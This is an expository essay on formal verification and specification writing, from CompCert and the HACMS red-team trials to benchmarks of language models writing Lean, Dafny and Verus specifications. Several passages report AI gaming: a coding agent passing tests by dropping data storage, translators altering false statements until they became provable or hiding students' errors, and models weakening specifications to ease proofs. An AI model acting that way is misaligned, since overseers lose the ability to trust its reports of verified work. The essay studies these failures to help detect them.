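The seL4 team checked the compiler's output for one program. Xavier Leroy instead verified a C compiler, CompCert, so that one proof covers every program it compiles. The theorem states that if the source program has well-defined behaviour, the compiled program behaves in a way the source allows. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the implementation and proof together come to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. They give two reasons why this took so much less work than seL4. A compiler's correctness can be stated briefly, whereas seL4 needs a long specification of its many operations. A compiler also divides naturally into passes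 that can be proved separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

Code compiled by CompCert ran 12% slower than code compiled by the ordinary compiler GCC at a common optimisation level. A tool that generates random C programs found bugs in CompCert's unverified parts. In six years of processor time, it found none in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler tested had bugs in that part.

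HACL* is a library of cryptographic routines written in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write the specification next to the code, and an SMT solver proves most of the resulting formulas. The proofs show that the code is memory-safe, matches its specification, and never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. This last property removes the most common timing leaks. A compiler then translates the code to C. Mozilla began shipping HACL* code in its Firefox browser in 2017.

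### Attacking verified vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such methods stop real attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), "blue teams" rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the work began and again after each of three 18-month phases. The hackers typically had six weeks, with access to the source code and all the design documents. Physical attacks were not allowed, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

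In the first round, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves.

In Phase 1, the blue team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, largely in a new language that generates memory-safe C. They proved that the quadcopter was memory-safe, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The red team failed to break in.

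Phase 2 was closer to how people build real systems, which always include some unverified software. The blue team ran seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the computer into two partitions. One held the verified code, including communication with the ground, and the other held Linux and a camera application. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application in one flight, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, with the same result. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers also attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard, and failed.

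Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, is more reserved. It credits the blue teams with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the zone its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification didn't match what people intended. The red team could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had put out of scope. Some users misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

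The programme had no comparison group, and the blue teams made many changes at once. Authenticating messages and isolating the camera software would have helped even without proofs. The attack from inside the Linux partition is the best evidence that the proofs themselves helped. The hackers began with the kind of access that usually leads to control of the whole machine, and seL4's isolation, the property its proofs cover, had to stop them.

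### Programs from proofs

The other line of work, program synthesis, derives the program from a specification instead of having a person write it. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed one version, deductive synthesis, in the 1970s and set it out in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980). They treated the specification as a theorem stating that every input satisfying the precondition has an output satisfying the postcondition. If the proof shows how to find that output, one can extract a program from it.

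Hoare's division problem shows how. The theorem is that for every x ≥ 0 and y > 0 there are a quotient q and a remainder r with x = r + y·q and 0 ≤ r < y. The proof is by induction on x:

- If x < y, take q = 0 and r = x.
- If x ≥ y, then x − y is smaller than x, so by induction there are q′ and r with x − y = r + y·q′ and 0 ≤ r < y. Adding y to both sides gives x = r + y·(q′ + 1), so take q = q′ + 1 and keep r.

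The two cases become the branches of an "if", and the use of induction becomes a recursive call:

```
divide(x, y) =
    if x < y then (0, x)
    else let (q′, r) = divide(x − y, y) in (q′ + 1, r)
```

This program needs no separate proof of termination, because the induction works only if x − y is smaller than x, which requires y > 0. Without that condition, the derivation fails at this step, whereas Hoare's triple holds even for y = 0, where his loop never ends.

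Finding the proof is difficult. A person quickly sees that the cases should be x < y and x ≥ y and that the induction should go from x − y to x, but a machine has to pick these from a huge number of possible steps. It also has to choose among proofs, because different proofs of the same theorem give different programs, some of them very slow. Deductive systems derived many small programs, but larger programs usually needed a person to guide the proof.

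### Programs that never stop

The division program takes an input, returns an answer and stops, but a traffic-light controller or a microkernel keeps running and has to respond to inputs as they arrive. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that, given a logical condition on the endless streams of inputs and outputs, would build a circuit that satisfies it or report that none exists. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published a solution in 1969.

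Suppose two devices share a printer. Device 1 requests it with the signal r₁, and the circuit grants it with g₁. Device 2 has r₂ and g₂. With G for "at every moment" and F for "now or at some later moment", the specification is

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), G (r₁ → F g₁), G (r₂ → F g₂)

The circuit must never grant the printer to both devices at once, and it must eventually grant every request. A circuit that grants the printer to each device in turn, even without a request, satisfies this specification. This might annoy users who wanted grants only after requests but didn't specify it.

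Some specifications contain no contradiction but are still impossible to meet. Suppose a circuit must output 1 exactly when the next input will be 1. Every stream of inputs has a correct stream of outputs, but no circuit can always produce it, because each output depends on an input that has not yet arrived. Synthesis therefore resembles a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the circuit chooses the outputs, and the circuit needs a strategy that wins whatever the inputs are.

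Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that, for formulas like those above, this problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The standard method first turns a formula of length n into an automaton, a machine that tests whether the streams satisfy the formula. This automaton can have about 2^n states. Its moves may depend on later input, which a strategy's moves cannot, and removing this dependence can make the number of states grow exponentially a second time. The resulting automaton can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, a number with more than 300 digits when n = 10. Pnueli and Rosner's result rules out a fast general method even if P = NP, because some problems in 2EXPTIME provably need doubly exponential time.

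Many useful specifications are much easier than the worst case. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a restricted kind of formula for which synthesis time grows only with the cube of the number of states. Researchers used this method to synthesise a controller for a widely used Arm data bus. But the number of states doubles with each added signal, which limits the method to fairly small controllers.

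### Learning from counterexamples

Another way to shrink the search is to have a programmer write most of the program and leave holes for the computer to fill. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues did this in 2006 with a tool called Sketch. The computer has to find values h for the holes such that the program is correct for every input x. Solvers are much better at finding values that satisfy a formula than at handling "there is an h such that for every x", so counterexample-guided synthesis splits the problem in two:

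1. Start with a few example inputs.
2. Ask a solver for hole values that make the program correct on all the examples. If there are none, report failure.
3. Ask a solver for any input on which the program with these values is wrong. If there is none, the program is correct, so return it.
4. Otherwise, add that input to the examples and go back to step 2.

Suppose a programmer wants to round an 8-bit number x up to a multiple of 8, and suspects that the program has the form (x + h1) AND h2. AND keeps a bit only if it is 1 in both numbers, and addition wraps around from 255 to 0. The result r must be a multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ r − x ≤ 7, where the subtraction does not wrap around.

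The first example is x = 1, for which the right answer is 8. The solver proposes h1 = 8 and h2 = 0xF8, which is 11111000 in binary and so clears the last three bits. The program computes 1 + 8 = 9, and clearing the last three bits leaves 8. The check in step 3 then finds that the program fails for x = 8, where it returns 16 instead of 8.

With 1 and 8 as examples, the solver proposes (7, 0xF8). The mask leaves 1 + 7 = 8 unchanged and turns 8 + 7 = 15 into 8. This is the usual solution, and it works for every x up to 248. But the check finds the counterexample x = 249, for which 249 + 7 wraps around to 0. With this example added, the solver finds no values that work. The right answer is 256, which doesn't fit in 8 bits, so no program of any form could return it. The mistake is in the specification, which needs the precondition x ≤ 248. With that precondition, step 3 finds no counterexample,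 which proves (7, 0xF8) correct for all 249 remaining inputs.

The solver proposed (7, 0xF8) this soon by luck. Of the 65,536 possible pairs, 2,187 give the right answer for x = 1, and 81 of those are also right for x = 8. One of the 81 is (7, 0x08), which fails at x = 9. Adding 9, 25, 57 and 121 to the examples, one at a time, cuts the number to 27, 9, 3 and finally 1. Six well-chosen inputs are therefore enough to identify the right pair, which is why the method often needs few rounds. With 64-bit holes there would be 2^128 pairs, too many to list, but a solver can rule out large groups of them at once. The search becomes difficult when a program has many holes or the formula involves hard arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

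If the programmer had written the specification in 8-bit arithmetic too, the search would have succeeded without a precondition. In that arithmetic, 0 − 249 wraps around to 7, so 0 counts as a correct result of rounding up 249. A memory allocator using this program would reserve 0 bytes when 249 were requested, and the program's proof would still be valid.

### Fiat Cryptography

The most widely used product of this line of work is for elliptic-curve cryptography, and it does almost no searching. Elliptic-curve cryptography helps to secure most web connections and needs arithmetic modulo large primes such as 2^255 − 19. Processors handle only 32 or 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces called limbs. For speed, experts used to write this code by hand for each prime and each type of processor, which was error-prone. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*,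 by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, quotes a message about OpenSSL in which a developer admits that several comments promising "doesn't overflow" are wrong, and the fix attached to the message was also wrong.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020) noticed that experts apply the same few techniques to every prime. Their system, Fiat Cryptography, contains general versions of these techniques, with proofs in Rocq that cover every suitable prime and word size. A user supplies the prime and word size, and the system generates the code.

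The prime 2^127 − 1 is one of their smaller examples. On a 64-bit processor, a number s has three limbs, with s = s₀ + 2^43·s₁ + 2^85·s₂. Multiplying s by t gives nine products, some of which have a factor of 2^127 or more. Reducing them would normally require a division, which is slow. But 2^127 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^127 − 1, so the program can simply replace 2^127 with 1. For example, s₂·t₂ has the factor 2^170 = 2^127·2^43, which becomes 2^43. The whole product is then

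(s₀t₀ + 2s₁t₂ + 2s₂t₁) + 2^43·(s₀t₁ + s₁t₀ + s₂t₂) + 2^85·(s₀t₂ + 2s₁t₁ + s₂t₀)

This has three limbs again and was computed without division. The limb sizes look unusual because the designers chose them so that 2^127 falls exactly on a boundary between limbs.

The general version of this calculation uses lists and loops, which would be slow. Once the number of limbs is set to three, the system works out everything that doesn't depend on s and t in advance, leaving a plain sequence of multiplications and additions. It then finds the smallest word size that can hold each intermediate result. If two numbers can each be as large as 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, one more than the largest value a 32-bit word can hold, so the system uses 64 bits for the sum. This is the same interval arithmetic that gives such loose bounds on deep neural networks, but it works well here because the code is short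 and its designers already arranged it to avoid overflow.

The proof connects the generated code to specifications as short as add(x, y) = (x + y) mod p. Users still have to trust Rocq's checker, the small program that prints the result as C, and the C compiler. The code avoids branches and uses only operations that, on many processors, take the same time for all inputs. This prevents timing leaks if the compiler preserves these properties and the processor runs the operations in constant time.

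The generated code is also fast. In a test of one complete operation on Curve25519, it took about 152,000 processor cycles. HACL* took 155,000, the best-known fast C version 169,000 and the best handwritten assembly 121,000. Google adopted the code for Chrome, and in 2020 the developers estimated that it handled about half of browsers' secure connections worldwide. Slides from a later talk, *Fiat Cryptography*, put the share at probably over 95%. Firefox also uses the code, according to a Lambda Days conference presentation.

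### Labour, search and specifications

Both lines of work stayed small compared with the world's software. The main obstacle to proofs by hand was labour. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Dividing a system into independent modules helps, but a microkernel has few. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were experts in formal methods.

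Keeping a proof up to date also takes labour. When the seL4 team added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, they changed less than 5% of the code, but the change broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. A small local optimisation might take a day to write and two or three days to verify. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because the verifiers first have to work out why it works, and its programmers made no effort to keep it provable. In 2026, however, Claude verified 123 existing libraries.

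Synthesis replaces this labour with a search, but the search grows so fast that the method worked mainly for short programs and small controllers. Fiat Cryptography avoided both problems because people had already found the algorithms and could prove each one correct once, then apply that proof to hundreds of uses. Few other kinds of software are uniform enough to reuse proofs this way.

Both methods also need a specification, which most software lacks. Specifications can be long, and seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. The first refinement step, which compared it with a separately written executable specification, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these changes concerned real bugs. Synthesis loses this check because the computer derives the program from the specification, without a second description of what people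 wanted, so any error in the specification carries over into the code.

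## Turning an intention into a formal specification

A proof relates formal objects, such as a program and a specification, or a detailed specification and a more abstract one. What people want from a program isn't a formal object, so no proof can show that a specification captures it. Writing it down more precisely produces another specification, which somebody must again compare with what people want. *IronSpec*, a paper on testing specifications, therefore describes them in its abstract as impossible to prove correct "by their very nature".

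Proofs can still reduce how much of a specification people have to review. The seL4 team proved that under their 4,900-line abstract specification, programs cannot change data without permission. Someone who cares only about that property can study its definition and skip most of the specification.

### A login-token checker

Suppose a website gives each user a token at login, and the user's browser sends it back with every request. A token t consists of a user name u, an expiry time e and a 16-byte tag m. The server computes the tag from u, e and a secret key k, using a function MAC (message authentication code) that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Someone without the key who changes the name or expiry time therefore can't feasibly compute the matching tag. A checker accepts or rejects each token.

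The obvious requirement is that it never accepts an invalid token, meaning one with the wrong tag:

accept(t) → m = MAC(k, u, e)

A program that rejects every token satisfies this formula. A careless author could write one by accident, for instance by comparing the tag's raw bytes with a tag written out as text, which would never match, but the first user to log in would discover the mistake. A hostile author could make the program reject only one person's tokens, or everyone's from a certain date, which would be harder to notice. Tests can miss similar failures. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test.

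The missing clause is that the checker must accept valid tokens. Together the two clauses give

accept(t) ↔ m = MAC(k, u, e)

The formula fixes the answer for every token but leaves out expiry. If an author forgets to check e, the program still passes verification, and a token stolen from an old laptop works forever. A hostile author who expects to be fired can leave out the check deliberately and keep a token. A program that rejects expired tokens fails verification, because the formula requires it to accept every token with the right tag.

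Adding the current time as an input fixes this:

accept(t, now) ↔ m = MAC(k, u, e) ∧ now < e

But the formula compares two numbers without units. Suppose an author stores e in milliseconds and reads the clock in seconds, both counted from 1970. Then e is about a thousand times larger than now, and the proof is still correct even though a token issued today stays valid for more than 50,000 years.

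The formula also covers only the checker's answer, not how long the checker takes to give it. Ordinary comparison routines go through the tag byte by byte and stop at the first mismatch. An attacker who wants to log in as someone else can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one the server takes slightly longer to reject, and move on to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, multiplied by the repetitions needed to average out noise, instead of up to 2^128. A careless author would write such a comparison by default, so a hostile author could write it deliberately and call it an oversight.

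Ruling out the leak requires a form of noninterference, which compares runs with different keys. If two runs have the same token, the same value of now and the same answer, they must take equally long, whatever their keys are. The clause is limited to runs with the same answer because the right answer depends on the key. No checker can satisfy the previous formula and also make everything an observer sees, including the answer, the same for every key.

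A hostile author could still write the key to a log file that an accomplice can read. To prevent this, the specification needs a frame condition, a clause that lists everything a routine is allowed to change. Even then, the checker accepts tokens from users who have logged out or changed their password, because no clause covers revoking a token. The specification also doesn't require the rest of the server to call the checker.

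### Four kinds of fault

The token checker can illustrate four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | No clause about accepting valid tokens | A program that rejects everyone gets a proof |
| Too strong | The checker must accept every token with the right tag | A program that checks expiry can't get a proof |
| Vacuous | The proof assumes that no two messages have the same tag | Every program gets a proof |
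| Faithful to the wrong system | The formulas describe a textbook token format that the server doesn't use | The proof is about a checker that nobody runs |

The vacuous example assumes that no two messages have the same tag, which is false because there are more possible messages than 16-byte tags. Under that false assumption, even a checker that accepts everyone can be proved correct. The mistake is easy to make because two messages with the same tag are so rare in practice.

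*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) calls a specification faithful if it allows exactly the inputs and outputs that the informal description allows. One of its examples is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, which returns −1 if the number is missing. A postcondition that accepts any position of the number is too weak. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it would allow position 3 for the number 20, although the leftmost is position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that never allows −1 is too strong, because no program can satisfy it when the number is missing.

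With preconditions, the effects are reversed. If the precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, the proof gets easier, but the program may do anything with a list that contains duplicates. A precondition that is too loose makes the proof harder. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code generation, a model omitted every stated constraint on the input and wrote the precondition "True". A binary search could not be proved correct with that precondition, because it doesn't work on unsorted lists.

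Weak and vacuous specifications are more dangerous than overly strong ones, which usually get noticed when a correct program fails verification. With a weak or vacuous specification, every step succeeds, so no failure reveals the mistake.

When a specification includes a model of existing code, it often accurately describes the wrong system. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* describes Claude's attempt to specify Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers using a protocol called Raft. Claude wrote the specification in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the allowed steps between them. The result compiled and ran, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

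Another model's specification of ZooKeeper, a system servers use to coordinate, described vote counting incorrectly. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote, the new vote overwrites the old one. The model instead put all votes into a set, as many textbooks do, so the old vote remained and could affect the count.

A textbook property can also be wrong for a particular system. In Raft, an entry counts as committed only when a majority of servers have saved it to durable storage. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) found that MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which is faster but less safe. Checking MongoDB against the textbook rule would flag this deliberate choice as a bug.

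### How often models write faulty specifications

SysMoBench, the benchmark behind the Etcd and ZooKeeper examples, covers eleven systems. It tests whether a specification compiles, runs, matches the real code and has the required safety and other properties. To test the match, it records the real system as it runs and splits the recording into single steps, each with a state before, an action and a state after. A model checker then tests whether the specification allows each step. SIGOPS reports that leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the required properties.

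These scores are for models working without much help. Specula, an agent from the same team, reads the code, writes a specification, compares it with recorded runs and repairs it until they agree. It gets full marks on the current SysMoBench tasks. Cheng and colleagues also used it on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, all of which they reproduced in the real code. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. So the low scores seem to reflect the difficulty of writing a specification in one go more than the limits of what models can do with feedback. But full marks cover only what happened in the recorded runs. In one SysMoBench recording, one kind of lock request never occurred, so the test couldn't evaluate that part of the specification.

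Other studies measure how faithfully models translate mathematical statements into Lean. This is simpler than specifying software but has the same problem, since Lean can check the translated statement's form and proof but not whether it keeps the original meaning. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and used a language model to introduce a subtle error into each. Eight tools translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If a tool translates a false step into a provable statement, it must have changed the meaning.

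In this study, a tool made x a natural number when translating the false claim that 3^x = 5 implies 3^(x+2) = 51, which made the claim provable. Given the correct version, with 45, the same tool correctly made x a real number, so it could evidently translate the statement properly.

All four tools trained specially for translation often "corrected" false steps in this way. Goedel, which was best with correct steps, also did this the most. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training tools to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models "corrected" false steps much less. The method can miss errors, though, because a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

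Feedback from the compiler can cause the same problem. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. The translated step wouldn't compile with the error in it, so the system kept revising until the error was gone, which hid the mistake from anyone using the system to find it.

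*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Lean translations that compile are also faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 percentage points of this 29.5-point gap were real errors. An earlier version of the study, which Tolmach and Klaus cite, reported 89.5% compiling and 60.5% accepted.

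Newer models do far better. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations from GPT-6 Astra and the same share from Claude Opus 5.5, both working without tools or a second attempt. A closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 compiled translations that the judge had rejected, so the judge's mistakes explain most of the remaining gap. Claude Opus 5.5 was itself one of the two models that did this review, although their verdicts had agreed well with people's on earlier cases. Human audits of older systems found that about 4% of accepted translations were wrong.

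Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site, to test how well models write program specifications. In each task, a model reads a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The researchers then run these on concrete examples, some that the specification should accept and some that it should reject. Many examples come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex did so on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Each model had a budget of $2.50 per task.

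Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct Python for 153 of 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong. When it reviewed its own specifications, it also approved 49 of the 191 that had a demonstrable error.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores, from a test of six models on 164 small programming problems. A specification in Rocq passed if a model could prove that it allowed the right output on every test case and could not prove that it allowed any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 28% of the problems. But when the same model tried to prove the right outputs for specifications that experts had written and cross-checked, it succeeded for only 30%. The 28% therefore mainly measures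 how hard the proofs were for a model from 2025. Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof doesn't show whether the specification was wrong or the prover was too weak.

### Changing the program to test the specification

One way to find a weak specification is to damage the program on purpose and see whether the verifier still accepts it. Take the checker

```
return m == MAC(k, u, e) && now < e
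```

and delete the second condition. If the specification requires only that accepted tokens have the right tag, the damaged program still gets a proof, which shows that the specification doesn't cover expiry.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automated this with 40 kinds of change and applied it to 794 Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the unnoticed changes found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. An unnoticed change doesn't always mean a fault in the specification, because the changed program may behave the same as the original. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore also searches for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters, since some specifications deliberately leave a choice open.

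The method can also miss weak specifications. A verifier may reject a changed program only because the old loop invariants no longer fit, even though the specification would allow the new behaviour. A bigger limitation is that the changes start from the existing program. If the checker never had code for revoking tokens, there is no such code to delete, and other small changes are unlikely to reveal that the specification lacks a revocation clause.

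### Proving simple consequences

A specification should imply things its author already believes, and a prover can check whether it does. For the token checker, one could try to prove that the specification allows only one answer for each token. The first version fails this test because it allows a valid token to be either accepted or rejected. The second version passes, even though it omits expiry. Trying to prove that every token is eventually rejected would expose the omission, but only if somebody thinks to try it.

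The most useful theorem of this kind states that the assumptions can all be true at once. It requires no knowledge of the application, and the usual proof is a concrete example that satisfies the assumptions. No such example exists for a MAC that never produces the same tag twice, or for a natural number x with 3^x = 5. One can also ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. If it succeeds, the specification is vacuous, but if it fails, the assumptions may still be impossible to satisfy.

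### Trying examples

People can judge examples more easily than formulas. A site's owner may not be able to read the checker's specification but can say whether the checker should accept a token that expired last year.

The examples used to test a specification have to include wrong behaviour. GPT-5.3 Codex passed 77% of the tasks when Agarwal and colleagues tested only whether its specifications accepted correct behaviour, but 58% when they also tested whether the specifications rejected wrong behaviour. The contestants' hacks found errors that the official tests missed, probably because contestants wrote them to break programs that had already passed those tests.

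But like any tests, examples cover only the cases somebody chose, and a single example can't show a timing leak.

### Writing the specification twice

Two people or models can formalise the same description independently, and a prover can then try to show that the two specifications are equivalent. If one token specification has now < e and the other has now ≤ e, the prover finds that they disagree when now = e, and the site's owner can decide which is right.

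*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) provides a good test of this method using CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. In CLEVER, a model's specification counts as correct only if it is proved equivalent to a human-written one. For the 80 problems whose human-written specification was sound, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 77 over two runs but proved equivalence for only 61. Much of the difference came from problem descriptions with several reasonable readings. When Claude had to list all the reasonable readings for 105 problems, it produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the human-written ones.

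This is a poor way to score models, but it would help someone writing a specification, because each disagreement points to something the description leaves open. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two specifications can be equivalent because both omit revocation or because nothing can satisfy either one. Zhang and colleagues note that different language models tend to make related errors, so a second model is less independent than it seems.

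### Starting from documents, tests and code

Much of what people want from existing software is already written down. A specification based on the heartbeat standard, for example, would have exposed Heartbleed. Anthropic had an agent find properties of existing code from its type annotations, function names, comments and other documentation. Existing tests are another source, and Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries used specifications made from fuzz tests.

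The code itself is a riskier source because it may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification, but the models sometimes wrote specifications that let one pass. Some of these specifications were too weak to exclude the bug, and others described the buggy behaviour as if it were the requirement. Having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the code didn't fully solve this.

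When the specification includes a model of the code, the model should match the code, including its bugs. Checking the model against recorded runs of the code helps, but an agent could pass that test by writing a model that allows everything. Cheng and colleagues therefore also check that the model never enters forbidden states. They require their agent to give evidence for each property, such as a comment or a past change to the code, which is how it learned that MongoDB's departure from Raft was deliberate. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the original program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. They also prefer a mechanical translator over a language model, because correcting one of the translator's rules corrects every translation that uses it.

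### Human review

Every other method ends with a person deciding whether a difference, a theorem or an example is what they wanted. People are not very reliable at this either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of translations. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. The agents found these errors while trying to prove things about the specifications, which suggests that a person should review a specification after a prover has worked on it.

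Review also takes skill. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) reports that in March 2026, its author and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good property about what must eventually happen, or about which steps are allowed, instead of an obvious statement about single states. The author asks how much a model helps if people need to know formal methods to get it to use them, and warns that the result might be out of date by June.

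If the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make a difficult proof easy by weakening the specification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) guarded against this by having at least two authors compare each precondition and postcondition that a model returned with the original, and record whether the model had strengthened, weakened or otherwise changed it. Once people have approved a specification, software can do much of this checking by rejecting any change to its text or to the definitions it uses.

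### Whether specification is the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that AI models can find proofs easily, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models of code. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations count as indivisible and whether the program can run out of memory. Lorica reports that Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, similarly thinks engineers' work may shift towards writing specifications and reviewing whether they capture what people want. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models' own specifications were a major bottleneck in tests on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python.

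The opposing view is that a few reusable properties cover much of security. Memory safety has the same definition for every C program, and memory errors cause most critical vulnerabilities. The rule against branching on a secret is also the same for every cryptographic routine. If a proof covers everything from the moment a program receives untrusted data, even the precondition can be simple, such as "any input of up to 64 MB".

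Some properties are specific to one kind of program but still short to state. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program whose main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. It now compresses a 212 MB test collection in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. The theorem doesn't guarantee that files get smaller, since a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it, but checking the size of the compressed files would reveal that problem.

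Memory safety doesn't ensure that every device logs out after a password change. A memory-safe token checker can't be taken over with a malformed token, but it may still accept everyone. The two views therefore apply to different parts of security. For memory safety, the main obstacle was the work of writing proofs, which models have greatly reduced. For rules about who may log in or which account a payment may come from, someone has to write a new specification for each application, and a mistake in it can be as serious as a memory error.

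Better models will probably make fewer translation errors, as the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest. But most of these benchmarks start from a written description that already specifies nearly every requirement, which a request for a login system rarely does. A model that knows the common attacks can propose clauses about expiry, timing and revocation, perhaps more reliably than most programmers, but the site's owner still has to decide how long a login should last.

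## How language models write code together with its proof

Verified code generation means producing a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a given specification. The output is a program and a certificate, the extra text that lets a verifier establish that the program terminates and meets the specification. Most systems built on language models produce the two in a loop:

1. The model reads the specification and writes a program and a first version of the certificate.
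2. The verifier accepts them, or returns errors and statements it could not prove.
3. The model uses this feedback to repair the certificate, change the program, or split a difficult statement into lemmas that it can prove separately.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the verifier accepts or the budget runs out.

People who use proof assistants have worked this way for decades. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* attributes the difficulty partly to the "microscopic pedantry" the work demands. A model can do hundreds of rounds of this work overnight.

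### Invariants or proof steps

With Dafny and Verus, the certificate consists mainly of annotations such as loop invariants. Take a program that finds the largest number m in a non-empty list a:

```
m := a[0];  i := 1
while i < |a| do
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The postcondition has two parts: m is in the list, and no number in the list is larger than m. Suppose the model's first invariant is that 1 ≤ i ≤ |a| and none of the first i numbers is larger than m. The verifier then proves the second part but reports that it cannot prove the first. The program is correct, but the invariant doesn't require m to come from the list. Once the model adds that m is one of the first i numbers, the SMT solver can prove the first part too.

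In Lean and Rocq, the model has to write the proof itself, and how hard that is depends on how it wrote the program. *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the same task. One version is recursive and computes the largest number in a list as the larger of the first number and the largest of the rest. Its proof is an induction with the same cases as the program, and the postcondition serves as the induction hypothesis.

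A shorter version uses a standard function called fold, which carries a running maximum m through the list:

fold(m, empty list) = m

fold(m, y followed by ys) = fold(max(m, y), ys)

Suppose the model fixes m and tries to prove by induction that fold(m, ys) is the largest of m and the numbers in ys. Lean then displays a hypothesis about fold(m, ys) and a goal about fold(max(m, y), ys), which don't match because the running maximum has changed. The model can fix this by proving the claim for every starting value, so that the hypothesis also applies to max(m, y). This stronger lemma serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in Dafny, and neither appears in the specification.

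Lean's display shows exactly where a proof is stuck, whereas an SMT solver that runs out of time gives much less information. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) argues that a model can't use a solver's pass-or-fail result to guide its search. De Moura created both Lean and Z3, one of the main SMT solvers.

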